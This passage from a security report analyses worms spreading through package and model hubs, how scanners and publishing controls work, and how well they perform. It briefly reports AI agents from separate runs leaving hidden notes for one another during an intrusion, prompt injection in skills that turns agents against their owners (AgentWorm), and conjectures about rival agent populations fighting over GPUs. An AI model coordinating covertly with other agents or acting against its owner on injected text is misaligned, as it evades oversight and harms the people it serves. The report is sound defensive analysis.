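Blaster, a worm that used a flaw in Windows, began spreading on August 11, 2003. Eight days later, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reported that someone had released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia was good at removing Blaster but sometimes failed to install the patch.

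Welchia's traffic also overloaded company networks and kept administrators from cleaning up Blaster, according to the security company Symantec (Internet News, *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*). On a security mailing list, Weaver (2003) passed on a report that Welchia had made three quarters of a US Navy and Marine Corps network unusable. He thought this should end the argument for "defensive worms".

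Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* reported that Symantec had counted more than 572,000 Blaster infections by the time a copycat of Welchia appeared. New infections had fallen by 15 to 20% in 48 hours. People were also patching and cleaning their computers, so these figures don't show how much of the fall Welchia caused.

In 2004, worm authors competed openly with each other. Some versions of Netsky, an email worm by the German teenager Sven Jaschan, removed the rival worms Bagle and Mydoom, and Netsky's code contained insults aimed at their authors. The rivalry produced more variants, all written by people, and by June there were about 29 versions of Netsky and 28 of Bagle.

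Hajime and Mirai competed for home routers and internet-connected cameras in 2016 and 2017, and neither worm eliminated the other. Both got in mainly by trying common passwords. Hajime then blocked several of the routes that Mirai used, so this contest came closer than most to the full blocking in Prakash and colleagues' model. But Hajime stayed only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it and left the device open to either worm again. Estimates of Hajime's size in April 2017 ranged from tens of thousands of devices to about 300,000.

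#### PCPJack against TeamPCP

The clearest case of competition from 2026 took place on cloud servers. TeamPCP, the group linked to CanisterWorm, had also put malicious code into developer tools such as the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, according to a July advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime center. On April 28, researchers found a worm that removed TeamPCP's tools from each server before installing itself. It then stole credentials and spread to other servers, according to SentinelLABS's *PCPJack*. The removal was clearly deliberate, because the worm also reported to its operator whether it had replaced TeamPCP's tools.

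SentinelLABS suspects a former member of TeamPCP but has no firm evidence. It gives no count of the servers that changed hands.

Attackers on cloud servers often mine cryptocurrency, which gives them a reason to remove anything else that uses the processor. PCPJack does no mining, and its operator's motive is only conjecture. The operator may have wanted to be the only seller of the stolen credentials, or to remove a noisier intruder before it attracted attention. PCPJack could take over a machine, but TeamPCP would still have had any credentials it had already copied from it.

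#### Why eviction changes the mathematics

PCPJack can spread to a server that TeamPCP already holds, which the two-virus equations do not allow. Ecologists model this as a trade-off between species that are good at reaching new places and species that are good at taking over occupied ones. If worm 1 can evict worm 2 but not the reverse, and defenders clear both equally fast, worm 2 survives only if

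R₂ > R₁²

A worm that evicts its rival and has a reproduction number of 2.5 would eliminate a worm with a reproduction number of 6, because 2.5² is 6.25, which is greater than 6. Without eviction, the second worm would win easily. Nobody has published reproduction numbers for PCPJack or TeamPCP's tools, so we can't use the formula to predict which will win.

### Whether worms evolve

Related worms have appeared on npm for more than a year, and the differences between earlier and later ones resemble evolution. Selection requires inherited differences that affect which copies survive, and the copies within a wave had almost none because they all followed the same fixed rules.

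The evidence is mixed on whether waves differ because defenders removed some designs faster than others, leaving the better ones for the next wave to copy. The MemTensor worm fits this explanation because it did not need the install scripts that npm had begun to block. But if removals were driving the changes, the old methods should have become rarer, and the Tensorlake worm still ran during installation two weeks later.

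There is better evidence for redesign by people. The attackers behind ChainDrop registered its web domains more than two months in advance. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cites the security firm Flare, which found that TeamPCP's strength came from automating and combining well-known techniques. It also describes a CanisterWorm component that destroys data on systems set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. This component does not help the worm spread, so it reflects what its developers wanted rather than selection for spread.

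Worm authors can still learn from what defenders catch. The npm worm that CrowdStrike reported in July waits hours or days before starting some of its functions, and its activity looks much like normal automation, according to Antipov. Both features make it harder to detect. An author could have added them after reading about earlier detections, without going through a long series of slightly different worms.

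To measure selection, researchers would need to record how long each variant survived and which of its features later variants copied. There have been too few waves for this, and each one changed several things at once. The record is also biased because it omits unnoticed worms. The best reading for now is that human designers rework the worms and defenders influence which ideas those designers keep.

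#### What evolved in Tierra

Programs can evolve without a designer. In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which he placed one self-copying program of 80 instructions. The copies, some of which contained random errors, competed for memory and processor time. When the memory filled, the system removed mainly the oldest programs and those that had made the most mistakes.

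Ray had not written any of the strategies that evolved. Shorter programs soon appeared, including parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used a neighbor's instead. Some hosts then became resistant, and other programs took processor time from the parasites. Later, some programs could copy themselves only in groups, and cheaters evolved to exploit those groups.

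Little of what happened in Tierra carries over to package worms. Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that a program with a small error would often still work, whereas a random change to ordinary code usually breaks it or has no effect. Package worms also copy themselves exactly, and defenders usually interrupt them early. Tierra ran for far more generations than the Toronto worm.

Plain-language instructions are closer to Tierra's programs, because agents reword them and a reworded instruction often still works. *Mind Viruses* and AgentWorm differ on whether rewording helps such texts spread. Parasites or cooperating groups might evolve among these instructions, but that is conjecture. Unlike random copying errors, a language model's changes depend on how it interprets the text.

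### Cooperation

The competition equations can also describe cooperation. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019) explains that two populations benefit each other if both competition coefficients are negative, and that one gains at the other's expense if the signs are opposite. Weak mutual benefit lets both populations settle at higher levels than they would reach alone. If the benefit is strong, both grow without limit in the equations, although real populations would run out of hosts.

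People behind malware cooperate. SentinelLABS reports that TeamPCP announced a partnership with VECT, a ransomware group, to make money from data TeamPCP had stolen. One attack can also make another possible, as when the compromise of Trivy led to that of LiteLLM. Neither kind of cooperation requires the programs to recognize one another.

Copies of a single worm can also cooperate, as copies of the Toronto worm did through a system the researchers designed. In its report on the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that agents from separate runs had left notes for one another on a shared package server in May.

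Populations of agents released by rival attackers might behave differently. While weak machines were plentiful, each population would lose little by sharing information about them, and both could benefit. Once GPUs became scarce, sharing would help a competitor, and the populations might start evicting each other. Agents that could run on different hardware would have less reason to fight, because species that need two resources can coexist if each is better at surviving on a different one. These are all conjectures from the models. Testing them would require two separately released populations on one isolated network, which no published experiment appears to have tried.

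## Scanning uploads

A scanner is a program that checks an item for signs of harm. A hub can scan an upload before anyone can download it, which prevents infections, or afterwards, which shortens them. In this section, "host" means an item on a hub, such as a package, a model or a skill.

### Four ways to scan

The oldest method compares a file with a list of known malware signatures, each of which is either a harmful file's checksum or a distinctive piece of the file. This is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but it can't recognize malware that isn't on the list. Eight malicious npm packages had more than 40,000 downloads by early October 2026, and public advisories did not cover all of the threats, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026).

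Other scanners apply rules about what a file contains, such as flagging any model file that calls a function able to run commands. Rules can catch new malware, but legitimate uploads often do the same things. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve powerful abilities and found at least one in 85% of them. Signs of running commands appeared in 58%, so a rule against that ability alone would flag more than half of the hub's skills.

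A language model can read an item's code and text together and judge whether the item matches its description. This is useful for skills, which can contain harmful instructions in plain language. But the results depend heavily on the model. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same skills. The lowest-scoring model found vulnerabilities in 35% of them and the highest in 95%.

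The slowest method is to run the item on an isolated machine and record what it does. This gives direct evidence of harm, but only of harm that happens during the test.

Published research shows that attackers can evade existing scanners.

### What each hub runs

GitHub said in April 2026 that it scanned every version of every npm package and that a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted on it. At that time, people could install a package before the scan had finished. On July 28 npm announced that it would scan new versions before release. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes, and npm then releases the version, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it.

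The announcement gave no error rates and did not describe the scanner. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues that five minutes is too short for the human review GitHub had described, so npm must now be blocking some packages automatically. That doesn't quite follow, because npm can release most versions in minutes and hold the suspicious ones for human review.

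Some legitimate packages, such as security testing tools, look like malware to scanners. npm now requires their maintainers to declare this and explain what the package is for. The declaration could help reviewers clear legitimate packages, even though OpenSourceMalware is surely right to object that no attacker will file one.

Hugging Face scans every file at each upload with ClamAV, a free antivirus program (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to detect malicious code in common model formats. Hugging Face also developed picklescan, which checks pickle files against a set of rules, and it adds scan results from outside companies, including JFrog and Protect AI (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines many companies' malware scanners, announced a similar partnership. If a scanner marks a file as unsafe,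 visitors to the repository see a warning.

ClawHub relies most on a language model. According to OpenClaw, an agent built on OpenAI's Codex weighs the results of several other scanners before ClawHub publishes a skill. These include ClawHub's own rules, VirusTotal, and SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for skills. ClawHub calls the whole process ClawScan and says it does not run the skill. The agent uses GPT-5.5, according to the software's documentation on pkg.go.dev.

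Companies can also scan what they install. In October, GitHub introduced a package firewall that checks npm packages for known malware before installation, according to *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Zorz, 2026).

### Watching models run

Ali and Case produced the counts of malicious models given earlier using ModelShield, a tool that runs each model. Loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of requests to the operating system, such as requests to open files or connect to a network, so a plain record of them is hard to interpret. ModelShield records which step of loading or running the model caused each request, and it also tracks any other programs the model starts.

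The tool then compares the sequence of requests with 195 attack patterns. Opening a password file raises an alarm only if a harmful step follows, such as sending the contents to another computer. ModelShield also runs each model on an artificial input, because 19 of the 41 malicious models from the spring scan acted only when run on an input.

Ali and Case tested it on an independent collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. The table leaves out two tools that flagged every harmless file.

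| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allows only the functions that a type of model needs | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Rules | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Rules | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Rules | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield missed 37 malicious files, more than any other tool in the table. But 28 of them did no harm in the test, mostly because they were broken or were demonstrations that only printed a message. The other nine needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked. Of the 56 files that could have done harm on a suitable machine, the tool caught 47, or 84%.

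It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, which would mean many false alarms on a hub with millions of models.

#### How many Hugging Face had flagged

When ModelShield found the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, the hub's own malware scanner had flagged six of them and some of the files in a seventh, and had missed the other 34. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 23 of the 41 when Ali and Case ran it. The results may differ because the hub used a different version or settings, or because the count of models it flagged leaves out some of its other warnings.

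All seven flagged models were still available in September 2026. By then, Hugging Face or the uploaders had removed 12 others, none of which the scanner had flagged. A warning may still discourage some people from loading a model.

The 41 models don't allow a fair comparison between ModelShield and its rivals, because they were selected using ModelShield. Ali and Case's sample of 10,000 models is a fairer test. In that sample, the rule-based scanners together found eight malicious models, three more than ModelShield, but they also raised 557 false alarms. A hub would do best to use both ModelShield and the rule-based scanners if it could check that many alarms.

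Running uploaded models to check them is practical. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting the download, compared with under three seconds for the rule-based scanners. One copy could check about 4,900 models a day, which is more than the roughly 2,500 a day uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring scan (105,000 models over six weeks). However, the tool only accepts files of up to 5 gigabytes, and many of the largest models exceed that.

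### Three scanners on ClawHub

Xiong and Zhang compared the results of three scanners on ClawHub in June 2026: one based on a language model, one based on rules, and VirusTotal. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 of these (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446.

Few of these flags meant a scanner had found malware. The language model labeled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious". VirusTotal labeled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

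To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They judged whether each skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, then settled their disagreements. The percentages below are weighted to represent the 276 skills that the sample came from.

| Scanner | Share of worrying skills it flagged | Share of acceptable skills it flagged |
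|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| Rules | 22% | 5% |

The reviewers found a concern in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They were looking for anything that deserved review, including risks to privacy or money, so these figures don't show what share of actual malware the scanners catch. The test also covered only the 276 skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, which excluded newer and recently updated skills.

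Hossain and colleagues ran a narrower test on 78 skills they considered confirmed as malicious and 22 harmless ones. ClawScan flagged 29 of the 78 (37%) and VirusTotal flagged 15 (19%). Both scanners did worst when the harm was in the instructions. Of 19 skills that exposed an agent to prompt injection, ClawScan flagged three and VirusTotal flagged none.

The paper's own system, SkillVetBench, flagged all 78 and none of the 22 harmless skills. It starts with a language model's judgement, so its perfect score depends on choosing a suitable model. With so few harmless skills, a false-alarm rate of more than 10% could have gone unnoticed. The system then ran some of the suspicious skills in isolation and confirmed harmful behavior in six. This number is low partly because it ran only skills that another scanner had also flagged. Some of the 78 may also have been carelessly written rather than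 malicious. The paper describes one skill that saves a user's unchecked input to the agent's memory, which an honest author could easily have written.

Disagreement between scanners can be useful if they look for different things. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the ClawHub software development skills it examined, 19.6% were flagged by both VirusTotal and SkillSpector, 11.4% by VirusTotal alone and 17.3% by SkillSpector alone. The skills that only VirusTotal flagged mostly involved risky code, while those that only SkillSpector flagged often had instructions that were too broad or asked for unnecessary access. But together the scanners flagged nearly half of the skills, far more than a hub could reasonably block.

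### A known worm that passed

The Shai-Hulud program that returned to npm in September 2026 should have been easy to catch. It had the same checksum as the program in the AntV wave of May 19, according to Woollacott, and security companies had published detailed descriptions of it. Someone put it into four packages within an hour, 111 days after its last appearance. By then npm was holding new versions for 5 to 15 minutes to scan them, but all four packages still became available for installation.

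OpenSourceMalware had predicted in the summer that npm's scanner would miss sophisticated attacks but catch anything "reusing a Shai-Hulud pattern verbatim". About six weeks after npm's announcement, the scanner let an exact copy through. The security company Corgea (2026) reasoned that defenders should therefore expect slightly changed copies to pass as well.

It is unclear why the scan failed. The scanner may not have compared the files inside packages with known malware, or it may have raised an alarm that npm did not act on in time. Four packages are little evidence of how often the scanner fails, because npm does not publish how many it blocks. Checking every file against a list of known worms would take few resources and would have caught this worm.

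ChainDrop is a less clear case. It spread a week after npm's announcement, which gave no starting date for scanning. The worm's first package from another publisher appeared three minutes after the poisoned keyv. If someone had to install keyv first, the usual five-minute scan can't have been in force yet for that release. Scanning was in force by October, when npm released the malicious version of Tensorlake.

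### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner that rarely flags harmless items can still be wrong about most of the items it flags, because harmless items are so much more common than harmful ones. If ClawHub had 61,990 harmless skills, the number of skills Xiong and Zhang compared, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 620 false alarms.

The number of real alarms from the scanner would depend on how many skills were malicious. The table uses an assumed detection rate of 60%, about the best in the ClawHub study. The three counts of malicious skills are the 1,184 from ClawHavoc, the 210 that VirusTotal labeled malicious in June, and the five that Unit 42 found between February and May.

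| Malicious skills on the hub | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,184 | 710 | 620 | 53% |
| 210 | 126 | 620 | 17% |
| 5 | 3 | 620 | 0.5% |

So the same scanner would be useful during a large attack but mostly a nuisance in a quiet month. The last row is too pessimistic because Unit 42 surely did not find everything, while VirusTotal's 210 may include mistakes.

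If 1% of acceptable skills were flagged, one person could check the 620 false alarms in about 13 working days, at ten minutes each. The language-model scanner flagged 19%, which would produce about 11,600 false alarms and take one person roughly a year to check.

A hub would get fewer false alarms if it checked only new uploads. ClawHub grew by about 350 skills a day in the spring of 2026, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean three or four false alarms a day, and a 19% rate about 65. Updates to existing skills would add to that.

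Hugging Face hosts two million models, and about one in 80,000 is a real attack. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 20,000 harmless models along with some 25 real attacks. Attacks are more common on npm. GitHub said in April that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code, and that a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. By those figures, perhaps half of npm's alarms would be real. OpenSourceMalware gives a much lower count of about 46 malicious packages a day, which would make most alarms false.

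A hub could require two scanners to flag a skill before blocking it. If each scanner caught 60% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes were unrelated, this rule would cut false alarms from 620 to about six but catch only 36% of the malicious skills. Blocking a skill if either scanner flagged it would catch 84% but raise over 1,200 false alarms. Real scanners often make the same mistakes, so combining them would help less under either rule.

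### How much detection would stop a worm

Scanning before release lowers the infection rate β in the SIS model, because fewer attempts to infect a package succeed. Blocking a share d of poisoned releases has the same effect as making that share of packages immune. The reproduction number falls from R to R(1 − d), and the outbreak shrinks if d is above 1 − 1/R.

To stop a worm with a reproduction number of 4, a scanner that checks uploads before release has to block more than 75% of the poisoned ones. Scanning after release instead raises the removal rate γ, which would have to more than quadruple to stop the same worm by itself.

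A scanner that works after release also has to catch enough of the poisoned packages, however fast it is. Suppose each poisoned package causes another every day and stays up for four days if no scanner detects it, so the reproduction number R is 4. If the scanner finds a share d of them after an average of t days, R becomes 4(1 − d) + dt.

| Share detected | Reproduction number if blocked before release | Average time to removal needed if found after release |
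|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.56 | No speed is enough |
| 75% | 1.00 | No speed is enough |
| 80% | 0.80 | Under 6 hours |
| 90% | 0.40 | Under 16 hours |
| 100% | 0 | Under 24 hours |

The best scanner in the ClawHub study, with a 61% detection rate, would lower this worm's reproduction number to 1.56, which would slow the worm but not stop it. To stop it, defenders would then need to speed up removal by a little over half instead of fourfold. Some rule-based scanners for models caught more than 75% of malicious files in tests, but they also raised many false alarms.

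These calculations treat each release as a separate chance to catch the worm. Copies of a package worm are nearly identical, though, so a scanner that misses one will probably miss the rest. A scanner that detects 75% of worms might therefore stop those almost at once and leave the others with their full reproduction number of 4. To stop a worm the scanner misses, someone has to recognize it and add it to the scanner's list while it is still spreading. ChainDrop spread in a single morning, so the scanner would need that update within an hour or two to prevent most of the infections.

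Instructions that agents reword as they pass them on fit the formula better, because each new wording gives the scanner another chance to catch them. But a hub can scan them only when they arrive in a skill or another upload, because it has no access to the direct messages that agents send one another.

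## Control of publishing rights and provenance

Besides scanning uploads, a hub can limit who may publish and record where each release came from. Nearly all npm worms since 2025 have spread with stolen publishing tokens, so issuing fewer tokens or restricting what each one can do should slow even a worm that no scanner recognizes. In this section, "host" means a package unless noted otherwise.

### Narrow tokens

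The first Shai-Hulud worm copied itself into the 20 most popular packages that a stolen token could publish, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Suppose another worm does the same, and each infected package leads to an average of 0.1 newly stolen tokens before npm removes it. The reproduction number, which is the average number of new infections each infected package causes, is then 0.1 × 20 = 2. If every token could publish only two packages, it would be 0.2.

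| | 20 packages per token | 2 packages per token |
|---|---|---|
| Packages infected with the first stolen token | 20 | 2 |
| Reproduction number | 2 | 0.2 |
| Average total after five more rounds | 1,260 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, the outbreak grows only if each token covers more than ten packages. Popular packages are more dangerous because they reach more machines that hold tokens. If each poisoned package led to 0.6 stolen tokens, two packages per token would be enough for the outbreak to grow slowly, with a reproduction number of 1.2.

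ChainDrop infected about 400 packages across 14 scopes, an average of 29 per scope. If each scope had lost only one token, and that token could publish only two packages, the total would have been 28. It might have been even lower, because fewer infected packages would have exposed fewer other publishers.

Narrow tokens help only if their owners store them separately. A worm that finds ten tokens on one machine, each for two packages, can still infect 20 packages. Narrow tokens are also tedious to maintain, and azu (2025), in *npm Trusted PublishingでOIDCを使ってトークンレスでCIからnpmパッケージを公開する*, notes that projects with many packages in one repository often end up with a token for the whole organization.

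### Tokens that expire

npm used to accept "classic" tokens, which gave broad access to an account. It cancelled all of them in December 2025, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Logging in from the command line now gives a developer a token that lasts two hours, and tokens that can publish packages last at most 90 days.

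The 90-day limit does little against a worm's first wave, because the worm uses each token within minutes of finding it. It helps slightly more against lingering infections. If the ages of stolen tokens are spread evenly, about one in 90 expires each day, so an owner who cleans the machine within a week or two will usually end the infection before the token expires. The two-hour limit on sessions is much stricter, and npm also requires a second factor to publish during them.

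### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. A maintainer tells the hub which repository and automated process may release a package. When that process runs, the build service gives it a short-lived signed token containing the names of the repository and the process. The hub accepts the release only if these match the maintainer's settings. *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (2026), a proposal to add the method to Swift's package manager, presents it as protection against attackers who steal long-lived keys.

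In the worked example, trusted publishing lowers the 0.1 because developers' laptops no longer hold publishing credentials. Most infections that reach a laptop through a poisoned package therefore spread no further.

Build servers are still exposed. ChainDrop searched their memory for temporary publishing tokens (Walton, *ChainDrop*, 2026). Such a token works only briefly and only for packages that accept releases from that build process, but a worm already running on the server can use it immediately.

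The hub also has to check that a repository name still belongs to the same owner. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that anyone who claimed certain abandoned GitHub repository names could publish packages that still trusted those names. GitHub says it has shipped fixes. A trusted publishing setup now expires if nobody successfully publishes with it within 48 hours of its creation (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*).

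Trusted publishing on npm works only with a few large build services: GitHub Actions, GitLab and, since 2026, CircleCI. Maintainers who use anything else still need tokens. Those who switch to trusted publishing make their packages depend on the security of the company that runs their build service.

### Weaver's proposal

During the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that npm and all similar hubs should immediately require explicit human consent for every release, with a second factor that resists phishing. He said this would "effectively throttle these attacks before they can spread".

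The idea of an npm worm was nearly ten years old by then. According to a notice from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, researcher Sam Saccone warned npm in January 2016 that such a worm was possible. npm replied that the system was working as intended and that it planned no fix.

Weaver's argument fits the epidemic model well. A worm could still steal tokens, but each new infection would require the victim to approve a release. If victims approved a fraction *a* of the worm's releases, the reproduction number would fall from *R* to *aR*, so a worm with an *R* of 4 would die out if they approved fewer than a quarter. Most would probably approve far fewer, because they had not started the releases themselves. In the ChainDrop outbreak, ServiceTitan's maintainers would have found 141 unexpected releases awaiting approval.

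The type of second factor matters because people can type a one-time code into a fake website. Just before Shai-Hulud appeared, attackers posing as npm sent developers messages asking them to update their login settings. A passkey, a digital key stored on a person's device, works only with the real site. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that npm would stop accepting new one-time-code setups and phase out existing ones in favor of passkeys.

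The usual objection is that large projects depend on automated releases. They may publish dozens of packages together or release every night, and an urgent security fix can't always wait until a maintainer is available. npm has for some time offered a setting close to Weaver's rule. According to npm, a maintainer can require a second factor for a package and disallow tokens, but a person must then publish interactively.

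In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, which answers much of this objection. An automated process builds the package and uploads it to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. The upload itself needs no second factor, so automated builds can continue as before (InfoQ, *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step*, 2026). In *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*, Best (2026) describes tightening the release process of nuqs, a library with over three million weekly downloads.

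If a maintainer spent half a minute approving each of 141 packages, a single release would take over an hour, and many people would start approving without looking.

A more serious problem is that approval confirms only that a maintainer wanted a release. Tensorlake's malicious files were in the project's source code for about a day before its normal process built a new version. A maintainer who was expecting that version might well have approved it. Weaver's rule is therefore much stronger against the worm's later spread, when maintainers don't expect the releases, than against the initial attack.

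### What npm and GitHub changed

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) is GitHub's own account of its changes in late July. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarizes that account and notes that the moderate protections apply automatically, while the strongest two, staged publishing and trusted publishing, are still optional and unevenly adopted. The table also lists npm's earlier and later changes to publishing and installation.

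| Change on npm | Date | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | July 2025 | Optional |
| Classic tokens cancelled | December 2025 | Everyone |
| Second factor required to publish | December 2025 | Default for new packages only |
| Staged publishing | May 2026 | Optional |
| Install scripts of dependencies blocked | July 2026 | Default in npm version 12 |
| Tokens that skip the second factor can't manage accounts | July 2026 | Everyone |
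| Tokens that can only stage a release | September 2026 | Optional |
| Unused trusted publishing setups expire after 48 hours | October 2026 | Everyone |
| Tokens that skip the second factor can't publish directly | Planned for January 2027 | Everyone |

The measure in the last row matters most for worms, and it was slow to come. After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, SecurityWeek reported that GitHub planned to disallow tokens by default, among other changes. In early December 2026, more than a year later, a token that bypasses two-factor authentication can still publish to any package whose settings allow it.

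GitHub also changed some defaults in Actions, its build service. In situations that attackers commonly exploit, build jobs no longer fetch an outsider's code unless the project's maintainers allow it. Jobs that an untrusted person can start may read the shared cache but not write to it, which blocks the kind of route the TanStack attackers used in May. Administrators can also restrict who may start a job, but this restriction is off by default.

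#### Code that runs at install

npm version 12 blocks more than ordinary install scripts. It also stops the automatic compiling of components written in languages such as C++, and it refuses dependencies from outside the hub, such as a GitHub repository or a web address, unless the user allows them. Developers can review the blocked scripts and save a list of those they trust with the project, according to GitHub.

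In the model, this lowers the chance that an installation leads to a stolen token, but the effect depends on how carefully people write their lists. InfoQ expects the change to break builds whose owners never checked what ran during installation. Those owners may be tempted to allow everything.

#### Taking over an account

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account may not need a token to publish packages. npm now makes an important account read-only for 72 hours after its owner changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice. InfoQ quotes a reader who thought three days was far too short because maintainers travel and fall ill.

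Another reader described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author. Whoever owns the domain can receive a password reset at the address npm already has. The address doesn't change, so the 72-hour hold wouldn't start. A second factor would still stop the attacker unless they also bypassed it.

### What provenance proves

A provenance attestation proves where a package came from. The build service signs it, so someone who steals publishing rights and publishes a package from a laptop can't simply copy the attestation from an earlier version. But the attestation doesn't prove who changed the source code, whether that person had permission, or whether the code is safe.

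ChainDrop's first releases came from keyv's own release process, so their provenance was accurate even though the code was malicious. In September, Mascellino (2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. Anyone who treats valid provenance as proof that a package is safe will therefore trust some malicious packages.

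Attestations are still useful for detecting releases that bypassed the normal process. Most packages in ChainDrop's later spread were published with stolen credentials, and such releases would normally lack an attestation. If a package's earlier versions all had attestations, a new version without one is suspicious. The package firewall that GitHub (2026) introduced in October can check for this change before a build server or coding agent installs the package. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, reports that Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs, began enforcing its attestation policy in November.

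Suppose half of all packages had attestations and 60% of installations went through a tool that refused downgrades. A worm using stolen tokens would then lose 30% of its contacts, and its reproduction number would fall from 2 to 1.4. This would slow the outbreak but not end it, because the reproduction number would still be above 1.

#### Tracing and clean-up

After an attack, investigators can use an attestation to find the exact source code version and build that produced a bad release, then look for other releases from the same source. Nine of ChainDrop's 11 original packages came from a single change in one repository, so such a search could have found most of them quickly.

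Good records can also show that an attacker did not alter any packages. On November 23, 2026, an attacker ran commands on the web servers of Hex, the hub for the Elixir and Erlang languages, before its operators replaced the servers. According to Nesbitt, Hex matched all 23 releases from that period to its audit log and checked the files against their checksums. It found no changed packages, though the attacker may have read password hashes and two-factor secrets.

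#### Whether authors should sign packages

Some readers quoted by InfoQ want authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. For a decade, npm has declined to support this. One reader replied that Linux distributions are safer because fewer people can release updates and the updates are delayed. The same reader added that a compromised build server will sign whatever it builds.

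Both sides are partly right, because the benefit of signing depends on where the author keeps the key. The keyv attacker controlled a GitHub account, so requiring a signature from a key on the maintainer's own device would have stopped the release, but a key stored in the build process would have signed the malicious package automatically. Signing on a personal device works much like staged approval and has the same weakness if the person doesn't check the contents.

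### Signed models and known publishers

A developer can sign a model by calculating a checksum for each file and signing the list of checksums. Changing even one weight changes the file's checksum, so it no longer matches the signed list. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, signatures would have let outsiders check popular models for tampering without relying on the company's own investigation.

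A signature doesn't make a model safe, and it is of little use unless users know whose key it is. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI repository could have validly signed their files as "Open-OSS". A hub would also have to verify that a key or account belongs to the company it names. A prominent mark on OpenAI's real account might have helped more than a signature in that attack, since the victims followed instructions on a page that looked official.

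A model's signature also doesn't cover modified versions of the model. Quantizing a model changes its weights, so whoever quantizes it has to sign the new version. If that new signature also covered the original model's name, hubs could trace derived models more reliably.

Tools that agents reach over a network are harder still to sign. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that signing and provenance are largely absent from the public registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to use outside tools. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Many probably just changed hosting companies, but the protocol doesn't notify users of the move, so they couldn't distinguish it from a takeover. Popular servers were only slightly less likely than others to have serious weaknesses.

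### PyPI, Hugging Face and ClawHub

PyPI adopted many of these controls before npm. It introduced trusted publishing in 2023, required two-factor authentication for accounts in January 2024 and later added attestations. It also stops anyone, including an attacker with stolen credentials, from adding files to a release more than 14 days old. But projects that still used tokens remained exposed, as MemTensor was in September 2026.

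Hugging Face's single-model tokens are narrower than either kind of token in the worked example, because someone who stole one could poison only that model. No self-copying models are known so far, so these tokens mainly protect popular models from anyone who steals a token.

On ClawHub, the attackers mostly used their own accounts, so narrow tokens and trusted publishing would have made no difference. ClawHub requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old, but this reveals little about who controls the account. A limit on uploads would help more. Seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on January 31, and a limit of five new skills per account per day would have reduced that to 35. The attackers could have registered more accounts, but they would have needed 78 to publish the same number that day.

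### When the publisher is an AI agent

GitHub's notices about tokens and staged publishing set no separate rules for AI agents, although agents now do much routine work on code and some maintainers may let them release it. Such an agent can publish without stealing a token, so the danger is that text it reads, such as a bug report or a skill, makes it act against its owner, as AgentWorm did with OpenClaw agents.

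Narrow permissions are the most reliable control, because the hub enforces them whatever the agent decides. An agent that may publish only two packages can poison only those two. However, the figure of 0.1 from the worked example might be higher for agents. If they read one another's packages and messages all day, a poisoned package could reach another publishing agent more often than it now reaches a machine with a useful token.

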